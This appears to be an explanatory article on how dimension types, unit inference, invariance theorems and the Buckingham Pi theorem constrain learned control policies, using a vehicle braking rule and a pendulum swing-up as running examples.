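# Do Types and Dimension Checks Make Learned Policies Easier to Oversee and Correct?

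## Policies, types and physical dimensions

A policy is the rule an AI system, such as a soccer-playing robot or a car that brakes by itself, uses to turn its observations into actions. Machine learning now produces many policies, mostly as neural networks, which are hard to inspect and fix because their internal numbers have no declared meaning. One proposed remedy, borrowed from physics and programming languages, is to attach labels such as "length" or "time" to the quantities in a policy and have a program reject any rule that combines them senselessly, for instance by adding a speed to a distance.

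### Policies as networks and as programs

Formally, a policy is a function. *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020) gives the example of a soccer robot that can go to the ball, intercept it or kick it. Several times a second, the robot's policy takes the last action and the positions and velocities of the robot and ball, and returns the next action.

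A neural network policy computes such a function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The last layer's outputs determine the action. Positions and velocities go into the same sums, and a weight in the middle of the network does not represent any particular physical quantity.

A program policy is readable code, whether a person, a search algorithm or a language model wrote it, but it need not be typed. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes one for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The program computes a score for each of three actions and takes the action with the highest. The first score is 0.969 times the car's position,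 minus 30.830 times its velocity, plus 0.575. Anyone can reproduce the decision with a calculator, but it is harder to tell what the 30.830 means, because the code subtracts a multiple of a velocity from a multiple of a position and declares no dimension for either.

*DiPRL* (2026) presents a method for learning policies written as programs. It warns that the method may produce a readable but inferior program when the programming language lacks something the task needs, such as loops.

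### Dimensions, units and types

NIST, the US standards agency, writes the value of a quantity as a number multiplied by a unit. An obstacle 40 meters away is also about 131 feet away, and both values have the same dimension, length. ISO's *Quantities and units* defines a dimension as a product of powers of base quantities, "omitting any numerical factor", so the conversion factor between feet and meters is not part of the dimension. The international system has seven base quantities. Three of them, length, time and mass, are enough for most of what a moving robot has to reason about, and a short list of exponents records any dimension.

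| Quantity | Usual unit | Exponents of [length, time, mass] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | m | [1, 0, 0] |
| Time | s | [0, 1, 0] |
| Speed | m/s | [1, -1, 0] |
| Acceleration | m/s² | [1, -2, 0] |
| Energy | kg·m²/s² | [2, -2, 1] |
| Pure number or angle | none, or radian | [0, 0, 0] |

The arithmetic on these lists is simple enough for a machine to do. Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionless machine learning*, state it as algebra. Write a quantity as a pair (x, u), with x the number and u the exponent list. Then:

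- (x, u) + (x′, u′) = (x + x′, u) if u = u′, and otherwise the sum does not exist.
- (x, u) · (x′, u′) = (x · x′, u + u′).
- (x, u) raised to the power n = (xⁿ, n · u).

Dividing two quantities subtracts the exponents of their dimensions. Comparison, like addition, requires both quantities to have the same dimensions, so a speed can't be compared with a distance. Sines, logarithms and exponentials accept only pure numbers, because an exponential is a sum of different powers of its input, and applying it to a length would mean adding a length to an area.

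In programming, a type is a label on a value that determines which operations the language allows on it. A semantic type is a machine-checkable label that also records what the value means, and a dimension type is a semantic type written as an exponent list. Working versions of dimension types have existed since at least 2008, when Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* introduced the feature. It shows the F# compiler multiplying and dividing units along with the numbers, and rejecting a line that adds a height to an acceleration.

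F# puts the unit in the type, so it also rejects adding meters to feet. A checker that records only dimensions accepts that sum because both are lengths, so the conversion has to be handled elsewhere. A dimension type also can't distinguish torque from energy, since they have the same exponents, but a semantic type can. ISO notes that the two are, by convention, different kinds of quantity. The types used by Holtz and colleagues go slightly beyond dimensions by distinguishing a velocity vector from a scalar speed, although both have exponents [1, -1, 0].

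### A braking rule

One small policy is enough to try all this out. OpenStax's *Motion Equations for Constant Acceleration in One Dimension* relates initial speed, final speed, acceleration and distance. Set the final speed to zero, and a vehicle moving at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. A sensible vehicle brakes when that distance exceeds the distance d to the obstacle ahead:

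```
if v*v / (2*a) > d:
    brake
else:
    carry on
```

At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/10, or 40 m. This deceleration is realistic. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires automatic emergency braking systems in cars to command at least 5.0 m/s², and the OpenStax textbook uses the same figure for wet concrete and 7.00 m/s² for dry concrete. The stopping-distance rule assumes a stationary obstacle and brakes that act at once, but in the textbook's example a driver at 30 m/s travels another 15 m during a half-second reaction time.

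A dimension checker works through the condition from the inside out.

| Expression | Step | Exponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v | declared as a speed | [1, -1, 0] |
| v*v | add the exponents | [2, -2, 0] |
| a | declared as an acceleration | [1, -2, 0] |
| 2*a | a pure number changes nothing | [1, -2, 0] |
| v*v / (2*a) | subtract the exponents | [1, 0, 0] |
| d | declared as a length | [1, 0, 0] |
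| v\*v / (2\*a) > d | both sides equal, so the comparison is legal | true or false |

If the programmer or the learning algorithm omits the square on the speed, the left side becomes v/(2a), with exponents [0, 1, 0], which is a time. The checker rejects the comparison with a distance. Without a checker, the program would still run. At 20 m/s it would compute 2, and the vehicle would wait until the obstacle was less than 2 m away.

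Other mistakes pass the check. If the 2 were a 4, the rule would still compare a length with a length, but the vehicle would brake at 20 m when it needs 40. UCF's *Dimensional Analysis*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the same limit with the area of a circle, where the check rules out 2πr but not 2πr², which is also wrong. A sensor that reports feet also passes a check on dimensions alone, and the vehicle then doesn't brake until d reads 40 feet, about 12 m. A line that uses the distance to the car behind instead of the distance to the obstacle ahead passes too. A type that records units would catch the sensor error, and a type for "distance ahead" would catch the mix-up, if someone had declared them.

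A cruder policy might brake whenever d is below 40 m. The 40 m is a dimensional constant, a fixed number with a physical dimension, and it also passes the check. It suits a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s², but it is wrong at other speeds. Learned program policies contain many such constants. One soccer policy that Holtz and colleagues synthesized kicks if the ball is closer than 150 and the relative speed is below 100. The types identify these numbers as a length and a speed but do not record their units, though millimeters are the obvious reading for a robot of that size.

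### How a system acquires a policy

In imitation learning, a system learns its policy by copying an expert's choices. The expert may be a person or, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes, an existing controller that is too slow to run in operation. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Researchers often use both methods in sequence. Kohler and colleagues, for example, fit small programs to imitate networks already trained with reinforcement learning.

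Some methods need neither a network nor a reward. Holtz and colleagues use a constraint solver to fill in the thresholds of a rule from demonstrations. A constraint solver is software that takes a list of conditions containing unknowns and either finds values that satisfy them all or reports that none exist. For example, suppose the deceleration *a* in the braking rule is unknown, and a driver at 20 m/s brakes with an obstacle 35 m ahead but not with one 45 m ahead. The first observation requires 400/(2*a*) > 35, so *a* must be below 5.71 m/s². The second requires 400/(2*a*) ≤ 45, so *a* must be at least 4.44 m/s². The solver can return any value in that range. If another demonstration showed the same driver not braking at 30 m, *a* would have to be at least 6.67 m/s², and the solver would report that no value satisfies all three conditions. In Holtz and colleagues' method, the search then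 tries a different expression from among those the dimension rules allow.

### What "oversee and correct" can mean

The phrase "easier to oversee and correct" is too loose to test because it covers at least four separate things: a person can read the policy, a tool can verify a property of it, someone can locate a fault in it, and a repair stays local. A method may provide one of these without helping with the others.

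Reading is the hardest to measure, because there is no agreed definition of an interpretable policy. Kohler and colleagues concede this and instead use simulatability, which is whether a person can follow how the policy gets from a situation to an action. That can mean working out a single decision or reading through the whole policy, and a deep decision tree does well on the first and badly on the second. Lacking human readers, Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as plain sequential Python and measure its running time and its size in bytes. These measures are reasonable for comparing thousands of policies but poor for judging types, because a label such as "length" adds bytes without changing any computation, so neither measure can reflect what a reader gains from it. Research on program policies often includes no evidence from human readers. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which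 learns short rules for ordering factory jobs, argues that users can trace each choice through a few conditions, but leaves studies with human subjects to future work.

Verification means proving that a policy satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. A useful property for the vehicle would be that, at any speed up to 20 m/s, if the policy does not brake, the vehicle can still stop in time by braking at 5 m/s². One counterexample is enough to show that the faulty rule with a 4 in it violates this property. At 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 m ahead, the rule does not brake, although the vehicle needs 40 m to stop. Verification can therefore catch an error that a dimension check misses, but only after someone has written down the property, whereas the dimension check needs only the declared labels.

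The most obvious advantage of types is that they help locate faults. When F# rejects the sum of a height and an acceleration, it reports which units failed to match. With the unsquared speed, a checker would stop at the comparison and report a time on one side and a length on the other. The message would not show which side was wrong, since a mislabeled d could produce the same kind of error, but it would narrow the search to one line. A network that had learned the same mistake would brake late, and nothing in its weights would show where the mistake was.

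A repair is a small, targeted change that corrects a policy's behavior without retraining it from the start. Holtz and colleagues add an adjustable correction to every threshold in a program and have the solver find the smallest corrections that agree with ten new demonstration runs on the real robot. They report that ten runs barely change the weights of a comparable network. A small edit can still have wide effects. For example, changing a from 7 to 5 m/s² for a wet road alters one number but affects decisions at every speed. An engineer can work out from the program exactly which decisions change, namely those in which d lies between v²/14 and v²/10 (between 64.3 and 90 m at 30 m/s).

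### Where the types can go

Types and dimension checks apply most directly when the policy is a program, as in the braking rule. Every intermediate value then has a label, and the checker covers the whole path from observation to action. The drawback is that the policy must be written as a program, in a language that can express a good solution.

Types can also be attached to a network's inputs and outputs. Villar and colleagues first combine the inputs into dimensionless numbers, apply an ordinary learning method to those, and then multiply the result by a product of inputs that has the dimension of the desired output, such as v²/a for a stopping distance. If the units of the inputs change, the output then changes to match, whatever the weights are. The approach assumes that the dimensions of all the inputs are known, complete and consistent, which Villar and colleagues call a strong assumption.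 It also leaves the inside of the network unlabeled, so it does little to help a person read the policy or find the weight responsible for a mistake.

The remaining place for dimension checks is inside the network, where labels on the values passed between layers would prevent any layer from adding a length to a time. This is the most ambitious option, and its labels are harder to justify. A sensor reading has a dimension because of how the sensor works, while a hidden value has only the dimension a designer assigns it. Restricting which values can be added does not make a value labeled "speed" track an actual speed.

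## What a dimension check proves about a program

In the braking example, a person supplied the labels by declaring v a speed, a an acceleration and d a length. A compiler can work out many labels without help, and there is a theorem about how any program it accepts behaves on every input. Andrew Kennedy, who later presented F#'s units feature at Microsoft, set out the method for working out labels in *Programming languages and dimensions* (1996) and proved the theorem in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (1997). Neither work relates two units of the same dimension, such as the meter and the foot, so "length" and "meter" are interchangeable as labels in both.

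### Working out the labels

Kennedy writes num u for the type of a number measured in the unit u. The u can be a fixed unit, such as the meter, or a unit variable, a letter that stands for a unit the compiler hasn't determined yet. Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison follow the same rules for units as for dimensions. A nonzero constant such as 2 has no unit, but zero can have any unit.

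Without the rule for constants, the number 1 could take any unit, so a program could multiply a speed by 1 and use the result as a distance. Zero must be able to take any unit because otherwise a program couldn't test whether a speed is negative.

Units form an Abelian group under multiplication, which means that order and grouping don't matter, multiplying by 1 ("no unit") changes nothing, and every unit has an inverse. The exponent lists used for dimensions therefore work for units too.

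With these rules, the braking condition v\*v / (2\*a) > d can be typed by hand with no declarations at all:

1. Give v, a and d the unknown units u, w and z.
2. The product v\*v has the unit u².
3. The 2 has no unit, so 2\*a has the unit w.
4. The quotient has the unit u²·w⁻¹.
5. The comparison needs the same unit on both sides, so u²·w⁻¹ = z.

The rule therefore accepts any v in u, any a in w and any d in u²·w⁻¹. This is its most general type, because every other correct labeling can be obtained by substituting for u and w. Using m/s for u and m/s² for w gives meters for d. Using kilograms for both is also legal and gives kilograms for d. The compiler can infer from the formula how the three units must relate, but not that v is a speed.

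If the programmer forgets the square, the equation becomes u·w⁻¹ = z, which also has a solution. When v and a are declared as a speed and an acceleration but d has no label, the compiler accepts the faulty rule and infers that d is a time. A person who reads the inferred type may notice the mistake, but the compiler reports an error only if someone has also declared d as a length.

Solving for z was easy because z stood alone. In general the compiler has to find substitutions that make two unit expressions equal. Computer scientists call this unification, and here it means solving linear equations in whole numbers. In *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#* (2008), Kennedy solves u³·w² = kg⁶ by first moving everything to one side, which gives u³·w²·kg⁻⁶ = 1. The smallest exponent on an unknown is 2, so he replaces w with w·u⁻¹·kg³, which leaves u·w² = 1. He then replaces u with u·w⁻², which leaves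 u = 1. Undoing the substitutions gives every solution, u = t⁻² and w = t³·kg³ for any unit t. The procedure resembles Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors, since each round leaves smaller exponents.

Such a system of equations can have one solution, a family of them or none, as Haynes (2026) notes in *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management*. The braking rule, written in the equivalent form v > sqrt(2\*a\*d), can also illustrate the case with no solution. The built-in square root turns a num u² into a num u. Here 2\*a\*d has exponents [2, -2, 0], so u has [1, -1, 0], a speed. Without d, the exponents are [1, -2, 0], and no list of whole numbers doubles to that, so the compiler rejects the expression. Kennedy proved that his algorithm finds a most general type whenever a program has any type, and reports failure otherwise.

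### What follows for every input

Changing from kilograms to pounds multiplies every stored mass by about 2.2 and every squared mass by about 2.2², or 4.84. Kennedy's invariance theorem applies to programs that use only the operations above and contain no constants with units. If we choose any positive factor for each base unit and multiply every input by the resulting factor for its unit, then each numerical output is multiplied by the factor for its own unit, and yes-or-no outputs don't change.

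The proof goes through a program piece by piece. Multiplying x and y by k also multiplies x + y by k. Multiplying x by k and y by l multiplies x·y by kl. Multiplying both sides of x < y by the same positive factor doesn't change whether it is true. Any program built from parts that behave this way also behaves this way, including programs that call themselves.

If a function f turns a number in u into a number in u² for every unit u, the theorem gives f(kx) = k²·f(x) for every positive k. Setting x to 1 gives f(k) = k²·f(1). So for positive inputs, f either never finishes or returns a fixed multiple of the input's square, however complicated its code is.

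The same reasoning applies to stopping distance as a function of speed and deceleration. If a vehicle at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s², and we measure time in units of 4 s and length in units of 80 m, both inputs equal 1. The function then returns some number c, which means a distance of c times 80 m, or c·v²/a. Any other pair of positive inputs also equals 1 and 1 in suitable units, so the same formula holds for all of them, with the same c. The type therefore determines everything in the formula except the value of c, which is ½.

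A person checking the policy therefore needs only one test of this function. If it returns 40 m at 20 m/s and 5 m/s², then c is ½ and the function is right at every other positive speed and deceleration. A neural network that passed the same test could still be wrong at 21 m/s. The argument depends on the condition about constants. A rule that contains a fixed length, such as 40 m, can compare other lengths with it, so the theorem no longer restricts the rule in this way.

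A badly typed rule lacks this invariance. If the braking rule is missing its square, its left side is 2 at 20 m/s and 5 m/s², so the vehicle brakes for an obstacle 1.5 m ahead. When the same situation is recorded in feet, the left side is still 2 but d is 4.9, so the vehicle doesn't brake. In *Formalizing an Extensional Semantics for Units-of-Measure* (2008), Kennedy asks what goes wrong when a program with a unit error runs, and answers "Nothing!" The program doesn't crash or report an error, but its result depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

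The theorem's converse is false, so a dimension checker rejects some harmless programs. Kennedy gives the example (v − v)(v + t) = 0, where v is a velocity and t is a time. A checker rejects this equation because it adds a velocity to a time, but the equation holds in every system of units because its first factor is zero.

### Why arithmetic cannot produce a square root

The theorem also shows that programmers can't write some functions using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One example is a square root that works for every unit, taking a number in u² and returning one in u. The function can use only its input, in u², and constants with no unit. Multiplying and dividing these always gives an even power of u, such as u⁴ or u⁻², and adding or subtracting doesn't change the unit. So no expression except zero has the unit u.

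Adding loops and comparisons doesn't make it possible to write this square root function. Newton's method finds the square root of a number n by starting from a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with (x + n/x)/2. If n has the unit u², the guess must have the unit u, and the program has no way to produce a nonzero value with that unit. Kennedy proved that even in a language with recursion, a function of this type can only return zero or run forever. The program can use Newton's method if the caller supplies the first guess.

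The theorem protects against results that depend on the choice of unit, which can happen when a calculation starts from a fixed guess such as "1, in whatever unit". Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, uses one step of Newton's method to estimate the square root of 4 m², which is 2 m. Starting from 1 m, the step gives 2.5 m. Starting from 1 cm, with the area written as 40,000 cm², it gives 200.005 m. Practical languages avoid this problem by providing the square root as a built-in operation, which is why the rule v > sqrt(2\*a\*d) is legal.

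### Adding conversion

Kennedy's theory has no operation that converts meters to feet. In F#, the programmer writes the conversion factor, such as 3.28084 feet per meter, and the compiler checks its units but not its value. Eric Allen designed a small language for proofs that includes conversion as an operation and distinguishes units from dimensions. In that language, adding a length x in meters to a length in feet is an error unless the programmer first converts x by writing "x in ft".

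Conversion weakens the invariance theorem, because a program that converts meters to feet looks up their relative size. Allen defines a rescaling as a factor for each unit, which multiplies both the numbers stored in that unit and the unit's entry in the conversion table. If the factor is 2 for meters and 1 for feet, then converting a length x from meters with "x in ft" doubles both x and the conversion factor. The result is four times as large, although a result in feet shouldn't have changed. If the factor is 2 for both units, the conversion factor stays the same and the result doubles, as it should.

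Allen proves that a program without conversions respects every rescaling, as in Kennedy's theorem, and that a program with conversions respects every rescaling that multiplies all units of one dimension by the same factor. The guarantee cannot be extended further, because under any other rescaling some conversion of a nonzero value gives the wrong result. Neither theorem covers programs that contain a constant with a unit, such as a tolerance written into the code rather than supplied by the user as an input.

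Allen also gives a procedure that examines a program and returns one of three verdicts. In these examples, x is in meters and y is in feet.

| Program | Verdict | Effect of an error in the declared size of the foot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (x in ft) in m | certified | none, because the two factors cancel |
| x in ft | names the ratio m/ft | multiplies the answer by a known factor |
| (x in ft) + y | declines | changes one term of the sum but not the other |

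The rejection in the last line is justified. Let x and y both be 1, and set the meter equal to the foot, so that the sum is 2. Doubling the meter changes the sum to 5, but a result in feet should have stayed at 2. The factor by which the sum changes also depends on the values of x and y. The procedure rejects some harmless programs too, such as 0·(x in ft) + y.

For a vehicle whose sensor reports feet, the braking condition becomes v\*v / (2\*a) > (d in m). The procedure declines this condition because it requires both sides of a comparison to depend on the conversion table in the same way, and here only the right side depends on it. An engineer learns from this that an error in the table could change when the vehicle brakes. If someone had entered a foot as 0.3084 meters instead of 0.3048, the vehicle would brake about half a meter late.

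A separate test looks for contradictions in the table. Suppose it contains these three lines, the last with a typing error:

- yard = 3 foot
- foot = 0.3048 meter
- yard = 0.9 meter

Converting yards to meters through feet gives 3 × 0.3048 = 0.9144, while converting directly gives 0.9. The test divides the first by the second, gets 1.016, and rejects the table because the result isn't exactly 1. If the last line had 0.9144 instead, the result would be 1 and the table would pass. The general version checks every such dependency with exact fractions, and the full checker also rejects a table that leaves some conversion undetermined. But it can detect a wrong value only if that value contradicts another line, so it would miss foot = 0.3084 meter (the correct value is 0.3048) in a table with no other line about feet.

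The drawback of the extra power is that Allen's checker needs a program with its types already written out. It is still an open question whether a compiler could infer most general types when the language includes conversion.

### Altering the braking rule

Each line below changes the rule in one way, to show how much of this protects the vehicle. The last column shows what the vehicle would do at 20 m/s with brakes that decelerate it at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop.

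| Brake if | Dimension check | Behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v\*v / (2\*a) > d | accepts | brakes within 40 m, correctly |
| v / (2\*a) > d | rejects: time against length | would brake within 2 m |
| v\*v / (2\*a) < d | accepts | brakes beyond 40 m, carries on when closer |
| v\*v / (20\*a) > d | accepts | brakes within 4 m |
| s\*s / (2\*a) > d, where s is the speed of another car, here 10 m/s | accepts | brakes within 10 m |
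| d > 0 | accepts | always brakes |

The invariance theorem explains why these errors pass the dimension check. Reversing the inequality doesn't change any units, and the answer is still the same in feet as in meters. The 20 has no unit, so it only changes c from 1/2 to 1/20, and the type doesn't fix the value of c. Using the other car's speed passes because it also has units of speed. Requiring d > 0 passes because zero can have any unit.

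A dimension check therefore proves that a rule combines quantities only in permitted ways and, if the rule contains no constants with units, that it makes the same decision whatever units its data are in. Judging whether the decision is good requires a separate specification. The earlier requirement that a vehicle which isn't braking can still stop in time excludes the rules that use the reversed inequality, the wrong factor or the other car's speed, because none of the three brakes for an obstacle 30 m ahead. The rule that always brakes meets this requirement, so the specification must also state when the vehicle has to keep going. Types can't supply either requirement, but for a rule of the form c·v²/a > d, they leave only the question of whether c is at least ½ and not much more.

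### Shared dimensions and wrong labels

Energy and torque, the turning force a robot's motor exerts on a joint, are different quantities with the same exponents. So are heat capacity and entropy, according to the entry *kind of quantity* in JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement. A checker that records units still misses many cases. *Understanding Safety Levels in Physical Units Libraries* (2026), an article by the developers of the C++ library mp-units, lists the hertz and the becquerel, which count cycles and radioactive decays per second, and the gray and the sievert, which measure different kinds of radiation dose.

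The remedy is to name the kind of quantity as well as its dimension. McKeever (2024), in *Torque not Work, Representing Kinds of Quantities*, describes a checker that prevents a value named as torque from being added to one named as work. His rules let an unnamed product of a force and a distance be combined with either, so the checker can catch this mistake only when a programmer has named both values. Pusz, Berner and colleagues (2026), in *Quantities and units library*, propose finer C++ types that separate width from height, and report a committee poll in which 36 members saw value in standardizing the core of the library with such distinctions and none disagreed. The same approach could separate a vehicle's own speed from another car's. But somebody has to decide which distinctions matter, and JCGM's entry describes the division into kinds as "to some extent arbitrary".

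A program can pass the dimension check even when its labels are wrong. Suppose the sensor reports the time to collision in seconds, but someone declares that number a length in meters. At 20 m/s the rule compares the number with 40, so the vehicle starts braking 40 seconds, or 800 m, from the obstacle, and every line still passes the check. Relabeling can also hide an error that the checker had found. If someone declares d a time, the rule with the missing square passes. Even specialists make labeling mistakes, as in Kennedy's thesis, which gives torque and energy a time exponent of −1 instead of −2. Both his theorem and Allen's take the declared labels as given, so neither could reveal such a mistake.

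### Proofs as evidence

A theorem covers every program and every input that meets its conditions, including cases no one has tested. Allen wrote his theorems in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. His 11,100 lines of definitions and proofs have no gaps and rely only on the three axioms of Lean's standard library. The proof of a general law about substitution exposed a bug that every test had missed, in which one variable could take the place of another. The tests substituted in a pattern that happened to cancel out the error.

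Allen developed the paper and the proofs with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which drafted the prose and did much of the Lean work. OpenAI's Codex Astra later extended part of it. Who wrote the proofs matters little, because the kernel checks every step. But the kernel can't check whether a theorem means what the text says it means, so people still have to read the statements. Allen reports that reviews repeatedly exposed gaps between the theorems and the text, which Claude then closed by strengthening the proofs.

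Anyone relying on Allen's theorems about what programs compute also has to check their conditions. The theorems use exact real numbers, while a vehicle's computer uses floating-point numbers, which round. The two can give very different results in unusual cases. For example, if a fault makes the available deceleration, a, read zero at 20 m/s, the stopping-distance calculation divides by zero. In Lean's real arithmetic the result is zero, so the vehicle carries on. In standard floating-point arithmetic the result is infinity, so the vehicle brakes. Allen claims no correspondence between the two at such points.

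A proof about dimensions can't establish that a formula is true of the world. *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025) contains a Lean proof that the Lennard-Jones function, a standard formula for the energy between two atoms, is dimensionally consistent. Whether real atoms follow the formula has to be tested by measurement. The practical value of dimension checks also has to be measured, because it depends on how many of the mistakes in real programs and learned policies a checker would reject. McKeever writes that nobody knows definitively how often quantity errors of any form occur.

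## What dimensional analysis rules out in a policy

Kennedy's invariance theorem is about programs, whereas the Buckingham Pi theorem, published in 1914, applies to any function, including a lookup table or a neural network. It can therefore show exactly which policies a dimension rule excludes and whether any of them are good.

Suppose the value of one quantity depends on n others, and the relation holds whatever base units we use. Sonin (2001), in *The Physical Basis of Dimensional Analysis*, shows that if k of the n quantities are dimensionally independent, we can rewrite the relation with only n − k inputs. Each input is a dimensionless group, a product of powers of the original quantities in which all dimensions cancel. Quantities are dimensionally independent if none of them has the same dimension as a product of powers of the others. This makes k at most the number of base dimensions,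 and sometimes it is smaller. For example, three speeds involve both length and time, but only as length per time, so k is 1 and the inputs reduce to two ratios.

### Braking as a function of one number

The braking rule has three inputs, the speed v, the deceleration a and the distance d. Two of them are dimensionally independent, so the theorem leaves one group. To find it, look for exponents that make v^p · a^q · d^r a pure number:

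- The length exponents must cancel, so p + q + r = 0.
- The time exponents must cancel, so −p − 2q = 0.

Every solution is a multiple of p = 2, q = −1, r = −1, which gives the ratio v²/(ad). A dimensionally consistent policy that uses only these three quantities is therefore a function of that ratio alone. The correct rule is to brake when the ratio exceeds 2.

This follows from the same argument that gave the formula for stopping distance. In units where d and a both equal 1, the speed is v/√(ad), so the decision can depend only on that number, or equivalently on its square, v²/(ad).

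For a car at speed v, with braking deceleration a and an obstacle at distance d, the dimensionless number is v²/(ad). If the brakes deliver 5 m/s², this number is 2 at 10 m/s with an obstacle 10 m ahead, at 20 m/s with one 40 m ahead, and at 40 m/s with one 160 m ahead. A dimensionally consistent policy has to make the same decision in all three cases. That rules out "brake when d is below 40 m", "brake above 20 m/s", and any network whose decisions differ between the three. Testing also needs fewer runs, because covering every combination of ten speeds, ten decelerations and ten distances takes 1,000 runs, while covering ten values of v²/(ad) takes ten.

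*Dimensional Analysis* (Bridgman, 1922), the classic book on the subject, stresses that the theorem restricts only a function's arguments, not its form. A policy that brakes only when v²/(ad) is between 3 and 4 is therefore dimensionally consistent, even though it is dangerous.

With fewer inputs, the restriction can become absurd. If a policy receives only a positive speed and a positive distance, the two are dimensionally independent and form no dimensionless group, so the policy must either always brake or never brake.

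### Units equivariance and neural networks

Villar and colleagues define the property behind all this for functions whose outputs may have dimensions too. Let g be a list of positive factors, one for each base unit, and let g·x stand for the inputs x rewritten in the new units. For a number with exponents u₁, …, u_k, rewriting means dividing by g₁^u₁ · … · g_k^u_k. A function f is units equivariant if, for every g,

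f(g·x) = g·f(x).

The condition is that converting the inputs and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then converting the output. For example, the stopping distance f(v, a) = v²/(2a) is 40 m for inputs of 20 m/s and 5 m/s². One foot is 0.3048 m, so the same inputs in feet are 65.6 ft/s and 16.4 ft/s², and the formula gives 131 feet, which is also 40 m. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition becomes f(g·x) = f(x).

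Unless an equivariant policy's output is always zero, its dimension must be a product of powers of the inputs' dimensions. Such a policy therefore can't compute a nonzero braking force from v, a and d alone, because force involves mass and none of those inputs does.

An ordinary network breaks the condition in its first layer, where it adds speeds to distances. A layer with a single input also breaks it if its nonlinear function is, for example, the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. For a length of 1 m, tanh returns 0.76. In feet the same length is 3.28, and tanh returns 0.997, which is 1.31 times as much. For a length of 2 m, changing to feet multiplies the result by only 1.04. No single unit conversion can multiply the output by both factors, so tanh, like the exponential, can be applied only to pure numbers.

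This is why Villar and colleagues require nonlinear methods to receive dimensionless inputs. The rectifier, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is an exception. Doubling its input doubles its output, so it can take a length and return a length. The exception doesn't help much, though. Most networks also add a learned constant to each sum, and that constant would have to be a length too. Without such constants, a network that only adds and rectifies lengths always returns lengths that grow in proportion to its inputs, and it can never form v²/a. It is easier to build the dimensionless groups first and use them as inputs to an ordinary network.

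### One policy for many machines

So far a has been just another input, but in control problems it belongs to the context, the fixed parameters that define the problem. The state changes from moment to moment. In *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, Girard (2023) writes a policy as u = π(x, c), where x is the state, c the context and u the action, and asks what the solution for one context reveals about the solution for another.

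His main example is a motor that has to swing a pendulum upright. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the action is a torque. The context consists of the mass m, the length l, gravity g, the motor's torque limit, and a weight q, also in units of torque, that sets how heavily the task penalizes being away from upright compared with using torque. That makes eight quantities in all, with three independent dimensions, and so five groups:

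| Group | Role |
| --- | --- |
| torque / (mgl) | action |
| angle | state |
| angular velocity / √(g/l) | state |
| torque limit / (mgl) | context |
| q / (mgl) | context |

The divisor mgl is the torque that gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. Girard proves that if two contexts have the same values of the last two groups, they share one optimal policy in dimensionless form, because the two control problems are identical when measured in suitable units. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy is represented, so the policy can be a formula, a table or a black box.

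Suppose someone has computed the best policy for a pendulum of 1 kg and 1 m, with g rounded to 10 m/s², a torque limit of 5 N·m and q equal to 1 N·m. A second pendulum has the same mass, twice the length, a limit of 10 N·m and q equal to 2 N·m. In both, the torque limit is 0.5 of mgl and q is 0.1 of it. To find the best torque for the long pendulum when it turns at 1 rad/s:

1. Multiply the angular velocity by √2, the ratio of the two pendulums' natural frequencies, which gives 1.41 rad/s.
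2. Look up the short pendulum's torque at that angular velocity and the same angle.
3. Double it, because mgl is twice as large.

Girard computed lookup tables for nine pendulum contexts, divided into three sets of three. The contexts in each set were equal in dimensionless form, and their tables agreed after scaling, apart from small errors due to the grid. He got the same result for a simplified car on a slippery road, with wheelbases of 1, 2 and 3 m and matching proportions.

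This is useful for oversight as well as for saving computation. If a policy for the short pendulum fails from some starting position, its scaled copy fails from the corresponding position on the long one. A test or proof for one machine therefore applies to every machine with the same dimensionless context, as long as the list of parameters is complete.

But if the long pendulum keeps the 5 N·m motor, its torque limit is only a quarter of mgl, and the theorem gives no information about its best policy. Girard eases this restriction a little by identifying regimes in which one of the groups stops mattering. When the torque limit is at least ten times q, the best policy rarely reaches the limit, so only q/(mgl) has to match. When the limit is below a tenth of q, the motor nearly always runs at full torque, and only the ratio of the limit to mgl has to match. These cutoffs are approximate and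 specific to the pendulum, and finding them took the kind of computation across many contexts that the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

Completeness is also hard to achieve. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) count even the training simulator's time step as part of the context.

### A missing reaction time

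Suppose the brakes act 1 s after the policy decides to brake, and the list of inputs omits this delay. The vehicle covers v × 1 s before it starts to slow down, so it should brake at a distance of v × 1 s + v²/(2a). At 20 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², that distance is 60 m. An engineer who knows only v, a and d, and tunes the threshold on v²/(ad) at that speed, gets 400/(5 × 60), or 1.33.

| Speed | Right braking distance | Distance under the tuned rule | v²/(ad) at the right distance |
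| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 15 m | 1.00 |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 60 m | 1.33 |
| 30 m/s | 120 m | 135 m | 1.50 |

The rule brakes earlier than necessary at 30 m/s, but at 10 m/s it brakes 5 m too late, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

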